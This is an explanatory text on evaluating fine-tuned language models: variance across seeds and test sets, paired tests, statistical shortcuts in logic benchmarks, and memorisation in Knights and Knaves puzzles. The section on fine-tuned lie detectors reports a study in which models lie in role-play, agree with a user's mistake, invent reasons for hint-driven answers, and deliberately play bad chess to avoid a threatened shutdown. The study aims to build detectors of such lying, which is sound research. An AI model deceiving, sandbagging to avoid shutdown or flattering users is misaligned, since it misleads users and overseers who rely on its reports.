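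Some of the spread in scores between runs comes from luck on the particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a small and a large version of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase task. The small version's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The researchers estimate that it would have been 0.21 with unlimited test questions, so real differences between runs account for only about 7 percent of the variance. The top 15 percent of runs on the validation set beat the average on the test set by just 0.09 points, so picking the best seed barely helped. For the large version, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 with unlimited questions, so most of the variance reflected real differences.

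### Three seeds in a Greek reasoning study

Newer and larger models can vary a lot too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Accuracy didn't improve, so they built five more training sets to try to raise it. They then retrained one version of Qwen3.6-35B, changing only the seed, and tested it on 1,000 questions.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
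|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training recipe. They estimated the sampling error from the choice of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points, so an ordinary error bar would have left out the larger source of variation. The extra runs overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

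They also calculated how many seeds each version would need for a reliable comparison. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds and a true difference $\Delta$ between versions, a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per version. Their estimate of $\sigma$ was 4.4 points, which gives 11 seeds for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. But three runs give only a rough idea of $\sigma$, and their 95 percent interval for it runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the bottom of that interval, three seeds would be enough to detect the larger difference.

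The low score for seed 43 may not reflect worse reasoning, because that run often left out the requested answer line. The researchers also report that changing the seed cut the share of true statements a model labelled correctly in the logic questions from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it answered "unknown" instead. They regard this as a shift in the model's default answer, not a change in its ability.

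One effect on accuracy survived, a difference of 6.9 points linked to a second phase of training. This difference is no larger than the range between seeds, but the researchers estimated it from 15 separately trained models, and the probability that chance alone would produce it is 0.0008.

Other experiments found much less variation. *SD-Search* (2026) reports results from five training seeds for each of three methods on Qwen2.5-3B. Average scores across several question-answering tests had standard deviations of only 0.7 to 0.8 points, and scores varied slightly less with SFT than with the two reinforcement learning methods. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) used two seeds, which were convincing because the effect was so large. With both seeds, standard fine-tuning reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's chemistry answers with valid reasoning to about 10 percent by step 400 and to zero by step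 700.

Two runs can have similar average scores but differ more on some types of problem. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sequences of physical events, two runs of one method differed by 2.5 points overall. They scored 35.0 and 41.5 percent on problems with four events, but both scored 14.5 percent on problems with six. A researcher interested in harder problems would need to know how much scores vary between runs for each number of events.

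### Sampling at test time

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the model always choose its most probable next token, so their scores contain no randomness from sampling answers. Scores of reasoning models usually do. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine published models 20 times each without retraining them. Their tests included two competition sets, AIME'24 and AMC'23. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and AMC'23 has 40, so each is worth 2.5.

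They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between test runs. Their main results table, which covers more models and uses ten runs each, shows somewhat smaller ones, mostly 3 to 7 points on AIME'24 and never above 8.9. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs for test sets this small.

Repeating runs removes only part of the uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7 percent on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For a single run at that accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error formula gives 8.3 points. This total combines the variance between runs with the variance from the choice of questions, so the choice of questions contributes $\sqrt{8.3^2 - 4.8^2}$, or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run error from 4.8 to 1.5 points but leaves the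 error from the choice of questions unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises studies that treat the spread between runs as the whole error, because every run uses the same questions.

Some gains from fine-tuning are clearly larger than this noise. SFT on reasoning traces raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 12.3 to 30.5 percent on AIME'24 and from 7.3 to 26.0 percent on AIME'25 (the fine-tuned model is called OpenThinker). By contrast, the OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they repeated the tests.

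### Paired tests, and what they miss

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 112 afterwards. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 6-point gain would have a standard error of 5.0 points and could easily be luck. A paired test looks at the individual questions. If fine-tuning fixed 20 answers and spoiled 8, the standard error of the gain is

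$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{20 + 8 - \frac{(20-8)^2}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. This version still assumes independent questions. With templates, the comparison should use each template's average gain.

Wang uses HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, as an example. If two models score around 50 percent, their scores must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing their results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

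A paired test on one training run can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a training method. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four datasets to compare RoBERTa with a linear model that predicts persuasiveness from 55 features of the wording. They ran paired tests on a RoBERTa model trained with seed 42, and they also trained RoBERTa with ten other seeds.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, seed 42 | RoBERTa, average of ten seeds | Standard deviation between seeds | Linear model |
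|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63.3% | 54.0% | 10.8 points | 53.3% |
| CMV | 52.0% | 51.0% | 2.2 points | 58.5% |
| IBM | 51.7% | 54.3% | 6.1 points | 59.0% |
| UKP | 59.5% | 69.7% | 13.9 points | 77.5% |

On the Anthropic data, RoBERTa fine-tuned with seed 42 beat the linear model by 10 points (p < 0.001 in a paired test), but over ten seeds the two methods were practically level. This particular RoBERTa model was better, as the test indicated, but fine-tuning RoBERTa again would probably not have produced another one as good. On UKP, the same seed made RoBERTa look 18 points worse than the linear model, when the average gap was 8. All the runs used one fixed split, so the ten-seed figures don't measure variation between splits.

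### What a sound comparison needs

Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, changed the split as well as the seed. They fine-tuned five models to read the payee, amount, date and bank from synthetic images of cheques. For each of three seeds, they drew a new 80/20 split and retrained every model. Each split kept images with the same payee, amount and date together and preserved the mix of clean and damaged images. The two best models had mean F1 scores of 98.3 and 98.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, so there was no good reason to prefer the larger model.

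Because each split had its own single training run, this design measures the combined variation but cannot separate the effect of the split from that of the training seed. Separating them requires at least two seeds on each split. With $S$ splits and $R$ seeds per split, the standard error of the overall average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{split}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{SR}}$$

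Suppose splits vary by 10 points and seeds by 4, and the budget allows ten training runs. Ten seeds on one split leave an error of 10.1 points, while two seeds on each of five splits reduce it to 4.6. Researchers who train ten times on a single split therefore use most of their runs to reduce the smaller source of error. The 4.6 figure is somewhat too low if the splits share test templates.

Rotating the templates is one way to avoid that overlap. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a small text-generating network trained on three of the four templates in each category and tested on the fourth, with each template held out in turn. Its score averaged 82.4 percent, compared with 90.0 percent when training and test questions shared templates. A dataset with 20 templates could use five rotations, each holding out four templates. If the model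 has an even chance of solving each template completely, the average over all 20 still has a standard error of 11 points, and only more templates would reduce it.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the test data many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. For templated questions, it should redraw whole templates, keeping questions from the same template together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps repeated answers to a question together by redrawing whole questions, and it uses the same draws for both methods it compares. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, so a procedure that often finds a significant difference is unreliable. The equivalent for fine-tuning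 is to train the same recipe twice, as the Greek study eventually did.

Reports should give the score before and after fine-tuning for every split and seed, along with the average. If an average gain of 8 points comes from gains of 7, 8 and 9, the training probably helps across the dataset. If it comes from gains of 30 and 2 and a loss of 8, it is more useful to ask what the test templates in the split with the 30-point gain had in common with its training templates.

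Splits drawn from one source all share its peculiarities. Patel and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on 400 cheques from another dataset. The smaller of the two best models had scored almost the same across the three splits, but its F1 fell from 98.3 to 59.3 on the new cheques. Every cheque in its training data was from 2024, and it gave 06/05/2024 as the date of all 400 new cheques.

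## How a model can score well without learning the rule

The last-digit rule for primes and the telltale phrases in Corr2Cause are statistical shortcuts, surface properties of a question that let a model predict the answer without the reasoning the question calls for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that logic problems contain such shortcuts however carefully people write them. Their experiments used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model already small by the standards of 2022.

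### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues called their set of problems SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, then asks whether another statement about her follows. For example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rules: If kind and tired, then quiet. If quiet, then careful. If careful and rich, then proud.
- Query: Alice is careful?

Forward chaining can settle every question of this kind. It starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of each rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to add. Here the first round adds "quiet" and the second adds "careful", so the answer is true and the problem has a reasoning depth of 2. "Alice is proud" would be false, because nothing establishes that she is rich.

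Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and up to four times as many rules as adjectives, with one to three conditions per rule. Depth ranges from 0 to 6. The adjectives have no meaning here and every sentence follows a fixed template, so a model can't fail because of unfamiliar wording or missing knowledge.

BERT is also large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues proved this by choosing parameters by hand that make it carry out forward chaining. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one round. Within a layer, the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, copies each adjective's current truth value to the rules that have it as a condition. A true condition then has a value between 0.8 and 1, and a false one between 0 and 0.2. If the values of a rule's three conditions add up to $s$, the layer computes

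$$10\left[\max(0, s - 2.3) - \max(0, s - 2.4)\right]$$

If all three conditions are true, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion becomes true; if any condition is false, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Shorter rules get dummy conditions that are always true. A model with $n$ layers can handle $n - 2$ rounds this way, which is ten for BERT-base. With its parameters set by hand, the model solved every problem up to that depth. The proof does not show whether training can find such parameters.

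### Rules first or labels first

Choosing uniformly from all possible problems would make a poor dataset, since more than 99.99 percent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. In the rules-first method, they chose how many adjectives, facts and rules a problem would have, generated these at random, and then worked out the answer. In the labels-first method, they chose which adjectives were true before adding facts and rules consistent with those choices. Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce some kinds more often than others.

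The researchers generated 80,000 problems at each depth, or 560,000 for each method, and fine-tuned BERT to answer true or false. They also trained a model on a mixture of the two datasets. To test that model, they altered the labels-first method slightly so that its problems tended to have more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
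| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 95.6% |
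| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 65.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

At depth 6, the rules-first model scored 95.5 percent on rules-first problems but only 57.3 percent on labels-first problems, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The labels-first model's accuracy on rules-first problems fell to 53.0 percent at depth 2, then rose to 69.2 percent at depth 6. A model that applied the rules but made occasional mistakes would do worse on longer proofs, so this one was evidently doing something else. A model trained on both datasets still fell to 55.2 percent at depth 6 under the slight alteration.

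Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, because the correct procedure is the same for every dataset. That conclusion is a little too strong for the rules-first model, which scored at least 99.3 percent on labels-first problems up to depth 2. The model may have learned a sound method for short proofs and used shortcuts for longer ones.

### Counting the rules

One shortcut is to guess the answer from the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so statements in problems with more rules are more likely to be provable.

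Suppose a problem uses four adjectives, A, B, C and D, gives A as the only fact, and asks whether D follows. If every rule has a single condition, there are twelve possible rules. With one rule chosen at random, D follows only if that rule is "if A, then D", a probability of 1 in 12, or 8 percent. With two rules, the probability is 20 percent, because 13 of the 66 possible pairs prove D: 11 include the direct rule, and 2 go through B or C. With three rules it is 34 percent, and with ten or more, D always follows. If half the problems in a dataset had one rule and half had ten, a model could answer "true" to the ten-rule problems and "false" to the one-rule problems and score 96 percent without applying any rules.

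In the real rules-first data, the answer is "true" for 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of problems with 80 rules. The share also tends to rise with the number of rules in the labels-first data, but it follows a different curve, so guesses tuned to one dataset go wrong on the other.

To check whether BERT used this shortcut, the researchers generated about ten times as many rules-first problems as they needed and kept a subset in which "true" and "false" were about equally common at every count up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the original rules-first model scored 88.3 percent on this balanced set, down from 95.5. It apparently used the count but relied on other information too, since the count alone would have given it about 50 percent.

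A new model trained on the balanced set did better on labels-first problems, scoring 68.1 percent at depth 6 instead of 57.3. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training seeds, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller than 11 points.

### Is it possible to remove every shortcut?

Zhang and colleagues think it is infeasible to rid the training data of every statistical feature that predicts the answer. The number of facts predicts it, and so does the average length of the rules, because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Combinations of features predict it even better, and some combinations may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

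The cost of balancing is easy to calculate. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", where $p$ is more than half. A balanced set can keep only as many true problems as there are false ones, which is $2(1-p)$ of the total. Ending up with the original number of problems therefore means generating

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. The researchers' figures for three features of the rules-first data show how quickly this grows:

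| Problems with | Answer is "true" | Problems to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

However, this applies only to generating problems at random and throwing most of them away. A generator could make matched pairs instead. In the example about Alice, changing "If quiet, then careful" to "If quiet, then proud" makes the answer false while leaving the number of facts, the number of rules and their lengths the same. A dataset of such pairs balances all three features in the table at once, along with any others that the edit doesn't affect.

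But the edit can create a new shortcut. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch to judge whether one letter implies another through a chain of up to five rules. In an early version of their data, they broke the chain in each negative example by adding an extra letter. A model trained on yes/no answers scored well, but tests showed that it was counting the distinct letters. After they corrected the data to remove this shortcut, even a larger model trained on 150,000 examples memorised the training answers and did no better than guessing on new problems.

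Removing every shortcut may not be necessary either. Zhang and colleagues note that shortcuts almost never determine the answer with certainty. The full procedure would therefore have a lower training loss than any collection of imperfect shortcuts, but the model didn't learn it. This is probably because shortcuts lower the loss early, after which only the few problems they get wrong push the model towards something better.

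### When training does find the procedure

Written-out steps made a large difference in Maltoni and Ferrara's experiment. When the training responses listed the chain of rules before the answer, a two-layer model learned from about 4,000 examples and solved new problems almost perfectly, though only about a fifth of the runs converged within 250 epochs. Reasoning traces don't eliminate shortcuts by themselves. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on traces for arithmetic problems such as $(a - b) \times c$ skipped the intermediate step more often when the value of $c$ allowed a shortcut to the result.

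Models can also learn a procedure from answers alone if the training problems make shortcuts useless. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path between two points in a network, which is equivalent to finding a proof from rules that each have one condition. A model trained on simple random networks did poorly when it had to look several steps ahead. The same kind of model was nearly perfect on every test set when it was trained on networks designed to make shortcuts useless. But a model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could handle only 13 or 14 steps at most, and learning became harder as the networks grew, even when the model had more parameters.

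Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a different cause of shortcuts. They trained two-layer transformers to identify which points in a random network are connected. The models were nearly perfect on new random networks but failed on almost every network made of two separate chains of ten points. They had learned to guess that two points are connected if both have many links.

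Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can trace connections up to $3^L$ steps long. Two layers can handle nine steps, the longest distance in a chain of ten points, so the models had enough capacity for the chains. They had trouble because some networks in their training data had connections too long to trace, and they could only guess at those. A model trained without these networks learned the exact procedure. This explanation doesn't readily fit SimpleLogic, where BERT can represent ten steps and the training problems needed at most six.

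The order of information in a problem also matters. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch to give only the final answer to arithmetic problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b". When every training problem listed its steps in order, the model learned to work through them internally. It was trained on problems of up to five steps, yet scored 99 percent on six-step problems and almost 90 percent on seven-step ones.

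When the researchers shuffled the steps, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 percent. The model had learned to string the numbers together, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the right answer, 9, when the second step is "b = a − 3". If that step is "b = 3 − a", the right answer is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2, or −1, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2. On five-step problems with the steps in order, the model trained on shuffled data scored 92 percent when no step subtracted a variable and 20 percent when one did. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had the same weakness when it answered three-step problems without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two steps subtracted a variable.

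The argument from SimpleLogic therefore applies best to a small model that learns from randomly generated problems with only a true-or-false answer, not to all learning from examples. Even answer-only training has produced contrary results on logic puzzles. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that training with feedback on outcomes, using chains that needed at most four steps, led to perfect results on chains of up to eleven. Most of these successes come from models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so they show what training can achieve in favourable conditions but are weaker evidence of what usually happens when developers fine-tune a pretrained model.

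### SimpleLogic with newer models

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) returned to SimpleLogic with problems of up to 11 steps. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 solved 100 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 93 percent. In a second version, which replaced the adjectives with strings of random characters, GPT-5 again solved every problem, while Claude's score fell to 65 percent. GPT-5 also learned from data, so its result is evidence against a general claim that learning from data cannot produce this kind of reasoning. However, it used far more computation than BERT, taking about 91 hours to answer the test questions instead of 10 minutes.

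The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on 40,000 problems of up to seven steps. On the version with ordinary words, Qwen3-1.7B reached 73 percent accuracy and BERT-base reached 71 percent, but BERT's AUROC was 0.76 and Qwen's was 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.50 is chance. Qwen's accuracy was already 65 percent before fine-tuning, even though only 6 percent of its replies gave a valid label and the researchers counted the rest as "no". The test set therefore probably has more unprovable statements than provable ones, which would make 73 percent less impressive than it looks.

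As on Corr2Cause, unfamiliar names lowered the scores. With random characters, BERT fell to 61 percent and Qwen to 53 percent.

### Shortcuts that carry over to another test

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can score using only shortcuts on questions from CLADDER, a program that generates yes/no causal questions. Each question describes which variables influence which, usually gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. A model can answer many of these by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This method is correct if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, but a model using the shortcut doesn't check whether that is true. For another type of question, the answer depends only on whether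 the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 87 percent using features such as the length of the question, a few of its probabilities and the presence of certain words. The researchers also fine-tuned four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on the answers alone. The models scored between 52 and 64 percent before fine-tuning, above 80 percent with 2,000 examples and above 94 percent with 16,000.

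Clarke and colleagues suspect that the models learned surface patterns, partly because models of very different sizes improved at about the same rate. But the fine-tuned models beat the random forest by at least 7 points, so they had learned something that its features don't capture. The forest did no better than chance on one type of question, which makes up about a tenth of the test. A language model that also guessed on those questions would need to get nearly 99 percent of the others right to score 94 percent overall. What the language models learned beyond the forest's features could be part of the correct method or a subtler shortcut.

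A gain on a second benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning unless a simple classifier fails to make the same gain. On CounterBench, which a different group wrote, the same four models scored about 50 percent before fine-tuning and between 59 and 72 percent after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples. The random forest scored 79 percent on CounterBench after training only on CLADDER, so the two benchmarks evidently share surface patterns, and the models' gain may not reflect causal reasoning.

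GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 percent on CounterBench even when they reasoned before answering. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that good CLADDER scores don't reflect general causal reasoning. The result could also mean that CounterBench's answer key follows a convention that the fine-tuned models and the forest learned from CLADDER.

### Fine-tuned lie detectors

Shortcuts also affect judgements that have no exact procedure. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to build a detector that would help people notice when a model is hiding something. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. In some, a model stated a belief when asked neutrally and then contradicted it while playing a role such as a company spokesperson. In others, it chose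 bad chess moves to avoid a threatened shutdown, agreed with a user's mistake, or invented a reason for an answer it had taken from a hint.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with LoRA to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single token. They trained the models on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples in each training set, and tested them on the other half.

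Fine-tuning a model to detect lies raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set. On new types, AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Training for more epochs or combining more datasets didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. Gains transferred only between settings that looked alike on the surface. Detectors trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked well on deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

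Unlike SimpleLogic, this task may not have one rule that covers every case. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a spokesperson may temporarily hold different beliefs, in which case it isn't lying. They also suggest that a model may be unable to tell that a hint determined its answer, in which case training could not teach it to report this. The labels are also uncertain. About a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and the researchers compared its judgements with a person's on at most ten examples of each type.

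Even so, the much larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. GPT-5 settled the labels, so this score may partly reflect agreement between two large models about what counts as a lie. But it suggests that the transcripts contain enough information to recognise most of these lies, and that the fine-tuned Gemma models learned to use only part of it.

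## When answers alone teach a procedure

Shortcuts and memorised questions do not explain every gain from answer-only training. In one of the clearest exceptions, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two pretrained models on the answers to puzzles about people who always tell the truth and people who always lie. The models memorised much of the training set but also improved on puzzles of sizes they had not trained on.

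### A two-person puzzle

Knights and Knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each person makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. One example from the study has two people, Oliver and Jacob:

- Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave.
- Jacob says that he is a knight if and only if Oliver is one.

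One way to solve it is to check all four possibilities:

| Oliver | Jacob | Oliver's statement | Jacob's statement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, Oliver would be a lying knight |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, Jacob would be a lying knight |
| Knave | Knave | False | True | No, Jacob would be a truthful knave |

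In general, let $B_i$ mean that person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be that person's statement. A solution to a puzzle with $N$ people must satisfy

$$B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

so each person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. Eight people have 256 possible combinations of identities. A program generates the puzzles and keeps only those with exactly one solution. It picks names at random and has 18 templates for introducing a statement, such as "Oliver told you that".

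The puzzle also has a quicker solution. If Jacob is telling the truth, he and Oliver are the same type, so Oliver is a knight. If Jacob is lying, they are different types, so Oliver is again a knight. Oliver's statement must then be true, which makes Jacob a knave. If one word of Oliver's statement were changed, so that he said he is a knight and Jacob is a knight, the same argument would show that Jacob is a knight. A model that had only memorised the original answer would therefore get the new puzzle wrong.

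### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues built a memorisation score on this idea. They made a small change to each puzzle and calculated the consistency ratio (CR), the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solved after the change. The score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 0.6, so its memorisation score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A model scores zero if it solves every puzzle in both forms, but also if it solves none, so a low score is a good result only if accuracy is high.

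Unreliable reasoning can also raise the score. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and uses a sound method, but makes random errors and solves only 80 percent of puzzles, whether original or changed. It would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Errors of this kind cannot raise the score above 0.25, because $a(1-a)$ is largest when the accuracy $a$ is one half.

### What the fine-tuned models could do

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately on each puzzle size from two to eight people. They used 1,000 training puzzles for each size except two people, for which they used 200 because there were too few distinct puzzles. They trained Llama3-8B with LoRA, mostly for 50 epochs, and GPT-4o-mini for five. The training answers listed each person's identity without reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if every identity was right.

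GPT-4o-mini reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on its training puzzles. The models' memorisation scores on eight-person training puzzles were around 0.5. Random errors could produce at most half that score, so the models had clearly memorised many of the answers.

As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but the share of solved puzzles that the models failed after a change fell. This can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy, which was also rising. In an invented example, a model at first solves 30 percent of the puzzles and fails 80 percent of those after a change, and later solves all of them and fails half after a change. Its memorisation score rises from 0.24 to 0.5, even though the share of puzzles it solves in both forms rises from 6 percent to 50 percent.

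Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on smaller and larger ones. The gains were biggest on puzzles with up to six people.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, again with answers only. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from about 1 percent to 52 percent. With 100 test puzzles, the standard error is 5 points, so the gain is far too large to come from a lucky choice of puzzles. There are about $10^{24}$ possible eight-person puzzles, so memorising 10,000 would not help much. Llama3-8B, trained on the same puzzles, solved 87 percent of three-person puzzles, up from almost none.

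These problems were hard for language models at the time. Of the 17 models the researchers tested without fine-tuning, the best solved 11 percent of the eight-person puzzles. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model they tested for comparison, solved 86 percent.

It is less clear whether the training created an ability or made an existing one easier to access. Before fine-tuning, taking the most common of 40 sampled answers raised GPT-4o-mini's score on eight-person puzzles only from 1 to 2 percent. But this method solves a puzzle only when the correct answer is the most common one, so the score does not show how often at least one of the 40 was right.

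### How far shortcuts could go

The puzzles contain a shortcut that works at every size. Suppose someone says that Zoey is a knight and David is a knave. This is false for three of the four combinations of Zoey's and David's identities, so without other information the speaker is probably a knave. If the speaker had said "or" instead of "and", the statement would be true for three of the four, and the speaker would probably be a knight. The same goes for "if Zoey is a knight, then David is a knave".

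A model could therefore guess an identity from one word and be right about 75 percent of the time for these kinds of statement. If every statement in a puzzle were of this kind and the errors were independent, the model would solve 42 percent of three-person puzzles, compared with 12.5 percent by random guessing. Some of the transfer between small puzzles could come from this shortcut.

On eight-person puzzles, though, the same method would succeed only 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini solved 52 percent, so it must have learned a better method. If its errors were independent, it would have to identify each person correctly about 92 percent of the time to reach that score.

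The model may have learned a procedure that is valid but incomplete. In one five-person puzzle from the study, Isabella says, "Alexander is a knight if and only if Alexander is a knave". That is impossible, so she is a knave. Alexander says she is a knight, so he is a knave. David claims, among other things, that Isabella is a knight, so he is a knave too. Aurora says David is a knight, which makes her a knave, and Zoey's statement about Aurora and Isabella is then false. Each deduction follows from the previous ones, so a solver doesn't have to try out possibilities. The researchers' program took 13 steps because it kept making assumptions and backtracking.

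A model that could make only direct deductions like these would solve many puzzles but get stuck when no statement offered a starting point. Xie and colleagues similarly ask whether the models fell short of 100 percent because they had learned rules that solve only some puzzles. Sorting the test puzzles by whether direct deductions alone can solve them would be a good way to find out.

### Swapping knights and knaves

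Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers swapped the roles, so that knaves told the truth and knights lied. On small puzzles this is worse than guessing, which suggests that the models kept using the old definition or repeating old answers. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards treating knights as honest. Fine-tuning would not have penalized such a bias, because every training puzzle used the same definition and the models could lower the loss without reading it.

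Other changes in wording reduced performance less. The researchers gave people unusual names, replaced knights and knaves with pairs such as heroes and villains, and reordered the statements. These changes generally produced lower memorisation scores than changes to the logic did. On Corr2Cause, by contrast, new variable names had greatly reduced the fine-tuned models' performance. The random names in the Knights and Knaves training data may have helped, since no particular name was tied to the task.

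The models had therefore learned something that didn't depend on who was speaking but did depend on knights being the honest ones. A general method for such puzzles would use the question's definition of a knight.

### Training on wrong answers

Xie and colleagues also trained models on data in which every answer contained at least one error. For each puzzle with $N$ people, they picked a random number from 1 to $N$ and reversed that many identities in the answer. Llama3-8B still improved on many puzzle sizes. The researchers suggest that it may have learned from the identities that remained correct.

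That explanation has a problem. If every number from 1 to $N$ was equally likely, the training answers reversed an average of $(N+1)/2$ identities, which is more than half. On five-person puzzles, each identity was wrong 60 percent of the time. The most common training answer, used for one puzzle in five, reversed every identity, so a model that learned this pattern perfectly would get everyone's identity wrong.

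Llama3-8B may instead have benefited from learning to give a complete answer. Before fine-tuning, it solved almost no three-person puzzles, although random guesses in the right form would have solved one in eight. GPT-4o-mini could already solve some small puzzles before fine-tuning. When it was trained on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, it didn't improve, and it got worse at puzzles with two to four people.

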